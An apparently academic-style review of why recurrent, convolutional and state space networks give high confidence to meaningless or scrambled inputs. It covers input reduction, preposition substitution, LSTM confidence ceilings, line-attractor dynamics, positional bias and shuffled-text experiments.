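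The problem is worst for sentiment, where one word can be enough to determine the label. Li and colleagues cite a review that calls the film *Chicago* "sophisticated, brash, sardonic, completely joyful in its execution". Input reduction left only "joyful", which the model labelled positive with 99% confidence. Most people would give the same label, so this isn't a fooling input.

### Replacing words with prepositions

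Li and colleagues tried to remove such clues by replacing words instead of deleting them. Their method, Annealing Genetic-based Preposition Substitution (AGPS), replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words from a list of 37 prepositions and leaves all other words unchanged. The *Chicago* review became "before is as, across, through, up for in its within", and the model's confidence that it was positive rose to 100%.

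The search needs only the network's output probabilities. To replace a word, it tries all 37 prepositions and keeps the one that gives the original label the highest probability. An evolutionary search then decides which words to replace, using the fitness score

J = v × (number of words replaced + 2.5 × P),

where P is the probability of the original label, or 0 if the label has changed, and v is a scaling constant. Because P can't exceed 1, replacing one more word is worth as much as raising the probability by 40 percentage points.

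The search runs as follows:

1. Make 40 copies of the sentence and replace one word in each.
2. Choose two parents, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
3. Make a child by swapping words between the parents at matching positions.
4. Keep the child if it is at least as fit as the better parent. If it is worse by an amount D, keep it with probability e^(−D/T), where T is a temperature.
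5. Replace one more word and apply the same test to the result.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are 40 new sentences, then multiply T by 0.85 and start the next round.

The search stops after at most 15 rounds and returns the best sentence it has found. If every replacement tries all 37 prepositions, a full run takes about 24,000 queries.

Step 4, the annealing step, lets the search accept worse sentences on the way to better ones, and it should become stricter as T falls. But T starts at 1,000 and is still about 100 in the last round, when the search would accept a child 10 points worse about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues don't give the value of v, so it's unclear whether 10 points is a large loss. If it's a small one, the search accepts nearly everything, and most of its success comes from choosing the best of 37 prepositions each time and saving the best sentence.

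### The same edits on a convolutional network and an LSTM

Li and colleagues ran both methods on a convolutional network and an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. This is the closest published comparison of the two kinds of network on nonsense text, since both were tested with the same task, datasets and edits. In the samples used, review sentences averaged 8.44 words in the SST-2 dataset and 18.62 in MR.

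| Dataset and network | Confidence, original | After deletion | After substitution | Content words deleted | Content words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, convolutional | 87.59% | 70.26% | 92.79% | 74.86% | 95.66% |
| SST-2, LSTM | 95.06% | 95.60% | 98.87% | 79.34% | 95.47% |
| MR, convolutional | 88.54% | 67.29% | 93.99% | 92.34% | 94.84% |
| MR, LSTM | 86.36% | 91.08% | 95.30% | 92.58% | 94.66% |

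Deletion cut the convolutional network's confidence by 17 points on SST-2 and 21 on MR. The LSTM's confidence barely changed on SST-2 and rose by almost five points on MR. MR is the better comparison because the two networks started with similar confidence there and their inputs lost almost the same share of content words. Substitution raised confidence in all four cases.

AGPS selects for confidence twice, first when it chooses each preposition and again in its fitness score. Input reduction only has to preserve the label, which in a two-class task means keeping confidence above 50%. A deletion method that also rewarded confidence might do just as well as AGPS, so the table doesn't show that substitution itself preserves confidence better than deletion.

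The stopping rule could also account for some of the gap between the networks. Input reduction deletes words until one more deletion would change the label. If a network's confidence declines gradually, it will be not far above 50% in the last version before the change, but if it stays high and then collapses at a single deletion, it will still be around 95%. Both networks could therefore be equally insensitive to most deletions and still have very different average confidence.

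The networks may also differ because of how they read short texts. A convolutional text classifier usually looks for patterns several words long, so one or two remaining words may match few of them, while an LSTM's gates can let a single word change the state a great deal. But recurrence is unlikely to be the reason for the LSTM's stability, because the transformers in the same study were stable too. After deletion, the three kinds of transformer tested on MR averaged between 90.89% and 98.28%, and the four on SST-2 were all above 96%. The convolutional network was the exception among the sentiment classifiers, but DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, also had a large drop on a paraphrase task, from 88.54% to 68.34%.

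Li and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They tested only one network of each kind per dataset, and they used each network to choose its own deletions, so the two kinds were tested on different shortened sentences. A better test would train several networks of each kind, give them all the same shortened sentences, and record their confidence after every deletion.

The reported accuracies also raise a question about the data, because they are unusually high and don't follow a consistent pattern. The LSTM scored 96.20% on SST-2, whereas the bidirectional LSTM that Wallace and colleagues attacked scored 86.4% on sentences from the same collection. The convolutional network scored 12 points below the LSTM on SST-2 and 8 points above it on MR. Li and colleagues drew 500 random examples from each dataset, and every accuracy in their results is a multiple of 0.2%, or one example in 500. They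 therefore almost certainly computed the accuracies on these samples and not on the full test sets.

Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.20% for RoBERTa on the film reviews in MR. They ran their experiments in TextAttack, a software package that also supplies trained models, and its documentation gives an accuracy of 90.3% for a RoBERTa model on the same dataset. If they used that model, a random sample of 500 unseen reviews would very rarely score as high as 95.20% by chance. Some of the 500 may have come from the training data, since Li and colleagues don't state which part of each dataset they sampled. In that case, the confidences partly reflect sentences the networks had already learned, and the convolutional network and the LSTM may have memorised them to different degrees.

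### Are the preposition strings meaningless?

Li and colleagues used a separate language model to measure how similar each string was to the original sentence, and did not test the strings on people. The average similarity was 0.60 for input reduction, which deletes words, and 0.597 for AGPS, which replaces them. By this measure, the two methods removed about the same amount of meaning.

The printed strings look much less meaningful than "joyful", but they aren't random. AGPS leaves articles, pronouns, conjunctions and punctuation in place, so the outline of the sentence remains. In one MR example, "It's a", "so", "that it's", "than" and "you" remained between repetitions of "among". Words such as "but" and "no" can also stay, and both can hint at the tone of a review. About one content word in twenty also remained.

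The prepositions can also carry information. An SNLI sentence about people standing still on a curb became "The within are without among on the until", and BERT or one of its relatives labelled it a contradiction with 100% confidence, up from 95%. "Without" expresses absence, so a classifier could have learned to associate it with contradiction. Since the search picks whichever preposition best supports the label, it will find such associations if they exist.

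### Starting from a real sentence

Nguyen and colleagues chose a class and, starting from noise or random patterns, searched for images that the network would assign to it. Deletion and substitution start from an input that the network already assigns to the class, so each edit only has to preserve that prediction. These experiments therefore show that the networks' predictions stay the same when the input loses its meaning, but not that a search starting from random words could reach any chosen class.

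In the SQuAD, SNLI and VQA experiments, one of the model's two inputs also stayed intact. The SQuAD model has to choose some part of the paragraph, and if one phrase stands out, it might choose that phrase for almost any question. Feng and colleagues showed randomly shortened questions to people but did not report how the model answered those questions. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much "did" contributed to the answer. They also applied input reduction to sentiment analysis and quiz questions, where there is no second input. They describe the results as similar but give no figures.

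A stricter test would be to take a preposition string that an LSTM labels positive, keep its articles, pronouns and punctuation, and search the 37 prepositions again for a combination that makes the label negative. If the search could reach 99% for both labels while keeping the same words from the review, those words couldn't be the reason for either label, and the search would have reached a label that the original sentence didn't have.

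## How a hidden state becomes confident on meaningless input

When Li and colleagues replaced almost all the content words in film reviews with prepositions, their LSTMs became more confident on average. This can happen only if the network's weights allow high confidence and words with little meaning can move the hidden state to where confidence is high. The limit that the weights place on confidence follows from the network's equations, but how words move the state is less certain because most of the evidence comes from networks processing ordinary text.

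### The ceiling on an LSTM's confidence

Because h = o ⊙ tanh(c), every hidden value of an LSTM lies between −1 and 1, and so does every entry of the vector s from which the network computes its logits. The logit of class k is

l_k = v_k · s + a_k,

where v_k is a vector of learned readout weights and a_k is a learned constant. The lead of class A over class B is then

l_A − l_B = Σ_j (v_Aj − v_Bj) s_j + (a_A − a_B),

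where j runs over the entries of s. Each term of the sum is largest when s_j is at the end of its range that matches the sign of the weight difference. The lead therefore always stays below

D_AB = Σ_j |v_Aj − v_Bj| + (a_A − a_B),

and the softmax function turns this limit into a ceiling on confidence:

p_A < 1 / (1 + Σ_(B≠A) exp(−D_AB)).

Suppose a network has two classes, three hidden values between −1 and 1, and no bias terms, and the two classes' output weights differ by 2, −1 and 1.5. The gap between the class scores is always less than 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the network's confidence stays below about 98.9% on any input of any length.

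Real networks have many more hidden values, and small weight differences add up. Deka and colleagues trained an LSTM with 64 hidden values on film reviews. It gave one review a 99.99% probability of being negative, then a 97.88% probability of being positive after they replaced some of the words. These probabilities require leads of 9.2 in one direction and 3.8 in the other. The constants add to one lead exactly what they subtract from the other, so they cancel when the two leads are summed. That sum, 13.0, must be less than twice the total of the absolute weight differences, so the total must exceed 6.5, an average of only about 0.10 per hidden value. If the average were 0.3, the ceiling on the probability would be above 99.999999%.

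A network reaches its confidence ceiling only if every hidden value goes to the right extreme at the same time, and the update equations may not allow that. The first token can't do this alone because, starting from an empty memory cell, it can change each entry by at most 1, which limits every hidden value to tanh(1), or about 0.76, in magnitude. After two tokens the limit rises to tanh(2), or about 0.96, so sequence length is no longer much of an obstacle.

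Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, derive tighter limits from the weights of an LSTM, for use in control systems. They start from the limit of 1 on each hidden value and calculate how far the gates can open for any input in the allowed range. This gives smaller limits on the memory cell and the hidden state, which they use to repeat the calculation. For example, if no gate can exceed 0.88 and no new content can exceed 0.96, the cell stays below 0.88 × 0.96 / (1 − 0.88), or about 7, and the hidden values stay below 0.88. The maximum lead, leaving out the constants, then falls by only 12%.

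### Why some convolutional networks have no ceiling

Many convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its output has no upper limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% far from the data in almost every direction. The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α:

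1. The ReLUs divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex, so the path αx can't leave a region and later return to it. After a finite number of crossings, it stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(w_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest w_k · x leads every other class by an amount that eventually grows in proportion to α, so its confidence approaches 1.

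The proof holds only if the classes have different weights w_k in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a trained network. The chosen direction determines the class, so the proof doesn't guarantee a fooling input for every class.

Pixel values have a legal range, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images. To test inputs within that range, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by α until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. They then moved the pixel values back into the legal range. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of the MNIST noise images and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 ones. A gradient search near smoothed noise images was just as effective, raising the MNIST network's average confidence from 46.3% to 100%, although the images had nothing in common with digits.

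The same multiplication has a different effect on an LSTM that takes continuous input, such as sound. As the first input grows, each gate approaches 0 or 1 and the new content approaches −1 or 1. Each hidden value then approaches −0.76, 0 or 0.76, so the logits approach fixed values and the confidence settles below 100%.

Text inputs can't be multiplied in this way for either kind of network, because the dictionary contains a fixed set of embeddings and "twice the word *good*" isn't one of them. This also limits the score of a convolutional classifier that keeps only each filter's highest score. With a 10,000-word dictionary, a filter three words wide can meet at most 10^12 different windows, so there is a maximum score it can give. For text, the difference between the two networks therefore lies in how they combine evidence along the sequence.

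### One weak token, repeated

A recurrent network with a single hidden value is enough to show how evidence can build up. Suppose that it reads the same weakly positive token again and again. The token adds 0.1 at every step, and the recurrent weight is 1.2:

h_t = tanh(1.2 h_(t−1) + 0.1), starting from h_0 = 0.

The network has two classes, and its score for "positive" exceeds its score for "negative" by 8h. After one token, h is tanh(0.1), or 0.0997, which gives a difference of 0.80 and a confidence of 69%. At the next step, the network adds 1.2 times this h to the new token's input of 0.1, so h becomes tanh(0.2196), or 0.216.

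The natural comparison is a convolutional filter with max-pooling. According to *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018), such a filter scores every group of n neighbouring words, and only the highest score survives:

p = ReLU(max over all groups u of u · f),

where u holds the embeddings of the group and f the filter's weights. If the filter looks at one word at a time and scores this token 0.1, the maximum of five scores of 0.1 is still 0.1.

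| Copies of the token | Hidden value h | Confidence, recurrent | Confidence, max-pooled filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 85% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 94.0% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 99.1% | 69% |
| No limit | 0.77 | 99.8% | 69% |

A filter three words wide could gain from the second and third copies, which fill its window, but not from the fourth. This limit comes from the pooling rather than the convolution, because a convolutional network that added up its filter scores would gain from every copy. Image classifiers, which have many layers, often gained slightly from repeated motifs.

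In the recurrent network, the gain in confidence comes from the recurrent weight. If that weight is 0, each copy overwrites the last and confidence stays at 69%.

| Recurrent weight | Hidden value after many copies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.07 | 63% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 99.8% |

With a negative recurrent weight, each copy of the repeated token partly cancels the one before. The recurrent weight also determines what happens if neutral words, which add 0, follow the repeated token. With a weight of 0.9, the hidden value fades towards 0 and the confidence towards 50%. With a weight of 1.2, the hidden value settles at 0.66, which keeps the confidence at 99.5% indefinitely.

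The readout matters less in this example. If the network averages its hidden values over all steps rather than using only the last one, confidence after five copies drops from 99.1% to 94%, but it approaches the same limit as more copies are added.

In an LSTM, the forget gate does most of this work. If a repeated token keeps the forget gate at f and writes the same amount w to the memory cell each time, the cell contains

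c_t = w (1 − f^t) / (1 − f)

after t copies. With w = 0.1, the cell never exceeds 0.1 if f is 0, but approaches 1 if f is 0.9 and 10 if f is 0.99. A forget gate near 0 therefore removes the effect. Weiss (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, reports that trained LSTMs do use entries of the cell as counters, whereas gated recurrent units (GRUs) did not learn to count in this way.

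The cell has a limit if the weights and inputs are finite, although *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes the cell as unbounded and the hidden state as bounded. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) proved that no cell entry can exceed 1 / (1 − f), where f is now the highest value that the forget gate can reach. At f = 0.999 that limit is 1,000, but the hidden state levels off long before then, since a cell value of 3 already gives tanh(3), or 0.995. Further copies therefore hardly raise the confidence, but they can make it harder to reverse. A cell entry at 10 has to lose about 7 before the hidden value falls to 0.995.

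### How trained networks add up words

The repeated-token calculation proves that a recurrent network can build up confidence in this way, but not that trained networks do. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for the mechanism in trained networks. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, on three collections of reviews, and then searched for hidden states that barely change when the network reads an input of zeros. Such a state is an approximate fixed point:

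h* ≈ F(h*, 0),

where F is the network's update. To find them, they started from states that the networks had visited while reading reviews and minimised the distance between h and F(h, 0). Each kind of network yielded about 500.

The fixed points lay roughly along a line, which pointed in the direction that the readout uses to separate positive from negative. This is called a line attractor, because a state near the line moves towards it and then stays almost where it is. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the line and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had much less effect.

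To measure how long a push lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the update near each fixed point with a linear approximation:

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_(t−1) + J_inp x_t.

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point, and the matrices J_rec and J_inp contain the derivatives of the update with respect to the previous state and the input. Along certain directions, each step multiplies the distance by a number λ, so a fraction λ^k remains after k steps, and the distance falls to about 37% after 1/|ln λ| steps. For the Yelp LSTM, this decay took about 1,000 words in the slowest direction, which lay along the line, and about 100 in the next two. In the slowest direction λ is therefore 0.999, and about 84% of a push would remain after 175 words, the average length of a review.

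Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The accuracy figures fit this. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, scored 93.37% on the Yelp reviews, against 95.05% for the LSTM. On IMDb film reviews it beat the LSTM, 88.53% to 86.93%.

The linear approximation had an error of around 10% per step, and these errors accumulated over a whole review until it classified much worse than the original LSTM. Without input, the one-value example with a recurrent weight of 1.2 drifts to 0.66 or −0.66 unless it is exactly at 0, whereas the trained networks could hold many values in between along the line. Both can accumulate evidence because they keep earlier evidence while new words arrive.

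With more than two classes, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) found that networks sorting news into three topics kept their hidden states close to a flat triangle, with one corner per topic. The word "football" moved the state towards the "Sports" corner by about the same amount wherever the state was. For N topics the shape has N − 1 dimensions, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the hidden state needs to store only those differences.

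Such a network does not need to track the total amount of evidence in a text, so a long article with equal evidence for every topic and a text with no evidence can produce the same hidden state. Aitken and colleagues found that networks that could assign several labels to one text, or none, instead kept a separate score for each label, so all the scores could be low at once.

Newer recurrent models may work differently. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) examined Mamba on a task that required tracking the probabilities of several hidden states. No single direction accounted for more than about 22% of the variation in its final layer. The task was not sentiment classification, so a Mamba review classifier could still have a line attractor, but that would need to be checked.

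### How context changes a word's effect

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found how a GRU trained on Yelp reviews takes context into account. If the network only added up words, "not bad" would count as negative. Instead, words such as "not" and "extremely" push the hidden state sideways, off the line, and while it is there the network responds differently to the next words. "Extremely" strengthens the effect of both positive and negative words, while "not" weakens or reverses it.

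The hidden state returns to the line within about five to ten words of such a modifier. Two sideways directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation among the states that followed these modifiers, and the effect along them faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed these directions from the hidden state at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to context but still added up positive and negative words. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected mechanism and saw the expected effect.

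They also added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model, letting modifiers temporarily change the weights of later words and giving extra emphasis to the beginning and end of a review. This raised the model's accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. Most of the GRU's gain from reading words in order therefore came from short-lived adjustments to a running total.

### What this predicts about word lists that fool

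If a sentiment network keeps a running total, a list of words that each push the total slightly in the same direction could fool it, even if the words don't form a sentence. With two classes, 99% confidence requires one class's logit to lead the other's by about 4.6. If each word added 0.2 to the lead and the effects simply added up, 23 words would be enough. A search could draw on the whole dictionary and pick words that look neutral to people but happened to appear more often in positive reviews. This is an inference, since none of the line-attractor studies searched for such lists.

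Several results fit the prediction. Deleting neutral words should barely change the running total, and Li and colleagues' LSTMs stayed confident as input reduction shortened film reviews. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", show that words with no obvious sentiment can strongly affect an LSTM. But the account also predicts high confidence for "superb wonderful excellent", which most people would label the same way. The running total therefore explains why an LSTM can be confident without grammar, but whether the input is meaningless depends on which words it contains.

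Some words, called modifiers, change the network's response to later words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for them and found "zero", "two" and "poisoning" as well as "not" and "never". A search for fooling inputs could combine modifiers with weakly positive words in ways that no reviewer would write. Because a modifier's effect fades after a few words, its position in the list should matter more than an ordinary word's.

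To check whether accumulation explains a particular fooling string, a researcher could measure the effect of each word separately and add up the results. If the sum is close to the lead for the whole string, accumulation explains most of it. If the whole string has a much larger lead, the difference must come from interactions between the words. It would also help to measure how far the hidden state moves from the line, because the line was located using states from real reviews, and nonsense may push the state away from it.

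The prediction doesn't hold for every task. Aitken and colleagues found that networks predicting star ratings tracked two quantities, roughly how positive the words were and how strong they were. "Horrible" had a different effect from several uses of a weaker word such as "poor", so repeating a weak word may not produce an extreme rating. A grammaticality classifier can't rely on a running total of words, because scrambling a sentence can make it ungrammatical without changing the total.

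### Recurrent networks as controlled systems

A control engineer would describe a recurrent network as a system with a state, the hidden state, that somebody can steer through its inputs. Deka and colleagues used this view to ask when a disturbance can push the state away from its normal path. They compare two copies of a network. One reads the original input x and the other reads x + δ, where δ is the disturbance. If e is the difference between their hidden states, and the steps are short enough to treat time as continuous, then

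de/dt = A e + B δ.

The matrix A describes how an existing difference grows or shrinks without further disturbance. B describes how the disturbance feeds into the state. Deka and colleagues choose

δ = α Bᵀ e,

with a small positive α. B itself depends on δ, but they prove that a solution exists if α is small enough. This disturbance contributes 2α‖Bᵀe‖² to the growth of the squared difference ‖e‖². That contribution is never negative, so the disturbance never brings the two copies closer together.

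The term A e could still do so. The theorem therefore also requires that μ(−A) < 0. The matrix measure μ gives an upper limit on how fast a linear system can grow, and a negative value for −A means that differences grow even without a disturbance. Under this condition, some disturbance makes the hidden states move steadily apart. A version of the attack that updates δ continuously also requires Bᵀe to be zero only when e is zero, so that the disturbance can always act on the difference.

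For a simple recurrent network with one hidden value and recurrent weight R, the condition becomes

R (1 − tanh²(R h + u)) > 1,

where u is the contribution of the current input. Deka and colleagues require the corresponding inequality for every h from −1 to 1, but no network of this kind can satisfy it. At one end of the range, R h + u is at least as large as R in absolute value, and the left side is then always below 1. The same argument applies to networks with many hidden values. Bounded states can't keep moving apart at a fixed rate anyway, because no two hidden values can differ by more than 2.

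In the repeated-token example, where R is 1.2 and u is 0.1, the inequality holds for h between −0.44 and 0.28, which corresponds to probabilities of "positive" from about 3% to 90%. A small difference between two copies of the network grows within that range as they process the same token, and shrinks outside it. A small disturbance therefore has the most lasting effect while the network's confidence is still fairly low.

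Even where the condition holds, the theorem doesn't prove that fooling inputs exist. It concerns the distance between two hidden states, which can grow in a direction that doesn't affect the readout, so the label need not change and confidence need not be high. The theorem also allows the disturbance to be any vector, whereas text inputs are limited to the embeddings in the dictionary. And since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a network that fails it may still be vulnerable. Deka and colleagues successfully attacked a simple digit classifier that can't have met their condition over the full range.

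They also derived an upper limit on how far a gradient-based perturbation can separate the two states. In this limit, the effect of the previous state on the next one appears in an exponent, while the effect of the input is only a multiplier. Reducing the recurrent weights should therefore restrict an attacker more than reducing the input weights by the same amount.

Miller and Hardt studied networks with this restriction built in. If the recurrent matrix of a simple network shortens every vector by at least a fixed factor, two different hidden states move closer together whenever they receive the same input. They call such a network stable. The one-value network with a recurrent weight of 0.9 is stable, yet the repeated token still takes it to 98% confidence. Stability makes the effect of a disturbance fade after the disturbance ends, but the token that causes the confidence keeps arriving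 at every step.

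## Order, length and memory in the sequences that fool

Recurrent and convolutional networks combine evidence along a sequence differently, so the inputs that raise their confidence may also differ. The best side-by-side comparison comes from genetics. In *Deep Motif Dashboard*, Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016) trained networks to recognise where transcription factors, a group of regulatory proteins, attach to DNA. These binding sites often contain a motif, a short pattern of DNA letters typical of the protein that attaches there.

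Three networks were trained for each of 108 transcription factors: a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states, and a hybrid that runs an LSTM over the output of convolutional filters. Every sequence had 101 letters, each A, C, G or T. Half came from real binding sites, and the other half were shuffled versions of these that kept the same counts of neighbouring letter pairs. Training should therefore have prevented a network from confidently predicting a binding site in scrambled DNA.

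To see what each network responds to most, Lanchantin and colleagues used class optimization, a gradient search that keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input to maximise

S_+(X) + λ‖X‖².

X is a table with four numbers for each position in the sequence, and S_+ is the network's score for "binding site". The second term controls the size of the numbers, but as written it keeps them small only if λ is negative. Each position in real DNA is encoded with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The search is a relaxation because it can use any numbers, including mixtures of letters. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how the networks scored the results once converted to letters.

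They compared the optimised sequences with JASPAR, a database of known motifs, which covered 57 of the 108 transcription factors. The accuracy measure in the table is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen binding site above a randomly chosen shuffled sequence.

| Network | Accuracy measure | Optimised sequences that matched the known motif |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.902 | 19 of 57 |
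| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.876 | 11 of 57 |
| Hybrid | 0.925 | 13 of 57 |

The LSTM's sequences matched known motifs least often, but a difference of eight in 57 could be chance. A sequence that matches no known motif also hasn't necessarily fooled the network. The LSTM's predictions depended on letters spread across the whole sequence, and a comparison with short motifs would miss such evidence even if it were real. The hybrid was the most accurate network and still produced fewer matches than the convolutional one. To prove that a sequence fools the network, researchers would have to convert the table to letters, check that the network's confidence stays high, and test in a laboratory that the protein doesn't attach.

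Lanchantin and colleagues also recorded how the output scores of the two networks with LSTMs changed as they gave each network the first letter, then the first two, and so on to the end. They repeated this from the other direction. In most of the sequences they inspected, the prediction switched to "binding site" near a known motif. Matches were less common in an automatic version of the test. The nine letters where the score rose most matched the known motif in an average of 53.5 out of 500 sequences for the LSTM and 113.2 for the hybrid.

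The same scores could show whether confidence in a fooling sequence jumps at one token or builds up gradually. But if a network was trained only on 101-letter sequences, its early scores, such as the one after ten letters, may partly reflect how short the input is.

### Where a word has the most influence

A network that uses only its last hidden state tends to respond most to recent tokens, and a bidirectional LSTM tends to respond most to the words at both ends. Maini and colleagues also tested whether training could remove this bias. They trained networks on 10,000 film reviews padded with Wikipedia sentences, which made up two-thirds of each text. When the review was in the middle, the bidirectional LSTM that used only its final states reached 50.3% accuracy, which is about chance. Averaging the hidden states gave 84.1%, and attention gave 86.7%. When the review was at the end, the final-state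 network reached 85.9%.

They also replaced short runs of words with the "unknown" token and measured how much confidence changed. On a topic-classification task, the final-state network responded mainly to words at the two ends of the text, even in texts of 50 to 60 words. The networks with other readouts showed no such pattern. A search against a final-state network could therefore concentrate on the first and last few words and fill the middle with almost anything.

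Averaging the hidden states spreads influence across more words but weakens the effect of each. In a 240-word review, a word that changes only its own hidden state affects one of the 240 terms in the average. If the change carries into later states, earlier words affect more terms than later ones, and the last word affects only one.

Many newer recurrent models have a simpler memory than an LSTM. Mamba is a state space model, which updates its state by

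h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t.

The current token determines A_t and B_t. A_t acts like a forget gate, multiplying each entry of the old state by a number between 0 and 1. Unlike an LSTM's forget gate, A_t doesn't depend on the previous state, and no tanh keeps the state between −1 and 1.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that, within one layer of a state space model, a token's influence on later outputs falls exponentially with distance. If no entry of the transition matrix A_t exceeds 0.99, at most 37% of a token's contribution to the state remains after 100 steps, and at most about 0.004% after 1,000.

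They tested the consequences on CIFAR-10 photographs, which the networks read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and classified at the end. The effect of random noise on 32 pixels depended strongly on where those pixels were. In the table, H3 is an earlier state space model, and RWKV is another modern recurrent design.

| Accuracy | No noise | Noise on first 32 pixels | Noise on last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
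| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so noise on the last 3% of the pixels left Mamba almost unable to classify the picture. A fooling search might need to control only those pixels and could leave the rest as noise. We can't tell from this experiment, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than confidence, and Mamba may have been unsure of its wrong labels. H3 lost far less accuracy, so the bias also varies between state space models.

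The pattern is weaker in language models. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) measured how strongly prompts influenced the next token in Mamba models. In one of them, the average influence was only 11% higher when the important information came at the end than at the beginning. The first token can also have a lasting effect. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) identified 142 questions, out of 5,153 in a word-prediction test, on which omitting the start-of-text marker made a large difference to some RWKV-7 models. The omission hurt the smallest models most, and a transformer was less sensitive to it.

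### Shuffled words

Shuffling a sentence changes only the order of its words, so it tests whether a network relies on word order or only on which words appear. In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) shuffled test sentences that four networks had classified correctly. One task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), and the other was to sort questions into six types, such as those about people, places or numbers (TREC-6).

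| Network | Same label after shuffling, SST-2 | Same label after shuffling, TREC-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.29% | 85.84% |
| LSTM | 92.20% | 94.18% |
| ULMFiT | 83.42% | 71.18% |
| BERT | 83.02% | 66.52% |

The LSTM's confidence was about the same for shuffled and original sentences. Across the four networks, median confidence on shuffled text was above 85% in most cases. The convolutional network was about as insensitive to shuffling as the LSTM, so the effect doesn't depend on recurrence.

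The words in many shuffled sentences are still enough to identify the right label, as they are in a list of compliments. Most people would guess that "Hawaii state a When did become" asks for a date, so sentences like this are weak examples of fooling.

Taware and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra class for shuffled sentences. The LSTM recognised only 33.06% of the shuffled film reviews and 28.43% of the shuffled questions, while BERT recognised 97.96% and 94.59%. ULMFiT is also built from LSTM layers but, unlike the plain LSTM, was first trained to model language on a large body of text. It recognised 97.77% and 91.91%. An LSTM can therefore learn to detect shuffled sentences, but a few thousand labelled examples weren't enough for the plain LSTM.

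A network may also store word order without using it for classification. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) examined an LSTM that encodes a sentence as a vector and then reconstructs the sentence from that vector. The vectors of shuffled sentences contained nearly as much information about length, content and word order as those of normal sentences. But the LSTM reconstructed shuffled sentences much worse than normal ones, so it still relied on normal word order when generating text.

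How much word order matters depends on the task. *Baseline Needs More Love* (2018) trained LSTMs on shuffled text and tested them on normal text. Accuracy hardly changed for classifying topics or for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews, it dropped to about the level of a model that ignores word order.

Grammaticality depends on word order most of all. *Out of Order* (2020) shuffled sentences that BERT-type transformers had classified correctly from CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Measured against the original labels, accuracy fell to 50.69%, while average confidence was 95%. If half of the original sentences were acceptable, a classifier that rejected nearly every scrambled sentence would get about the same score, and its confidence would be justified. Fooling such a classifier takes a search like EFSG,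 which found scrambled words that BERT accepted.

### Sequences longer than any in training

A sequence far longer than those in the training data may push a recurrent network's hidden state to values that never occurred in training, even if every token is ordinary. This cannot happen with fixed-size images, and length made little difference when EFSG attacked BERT, which has no recurrent hidden state.

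Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, isolated the effect of length. They gave Mamba small patches from random places in a picture of a handwritten character and had it reconstruct the picture. Models trained on up to 1,024 patches produced their best reconstructions from about 2,000. At around 4,000 the reconstructions became much worse, and the error soon exceeded that of a baseline that always predicts the average patch. Adding layers improved the reconstructions but didn't prevent this deterioration. A comparable transformer kept its accuracy on longer sequences, though its training had included every position code.

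All the patches came from real characters, so the individual tokens were normal. Many were redundant, since 4,096 patches contain four times as many pixels as the whole picture. Repetition can build up a recurrent network's confidence, and here it may have helped push the network's state out of its usual range.

A model that had lost all information about the picture could still match the baseline by predicting the average patch everywhere, much as a classifier can divide its probability evenly among the classes. Mamba's larger error means that it was producing specific but wrong details, which makes the result relevant to fooling.

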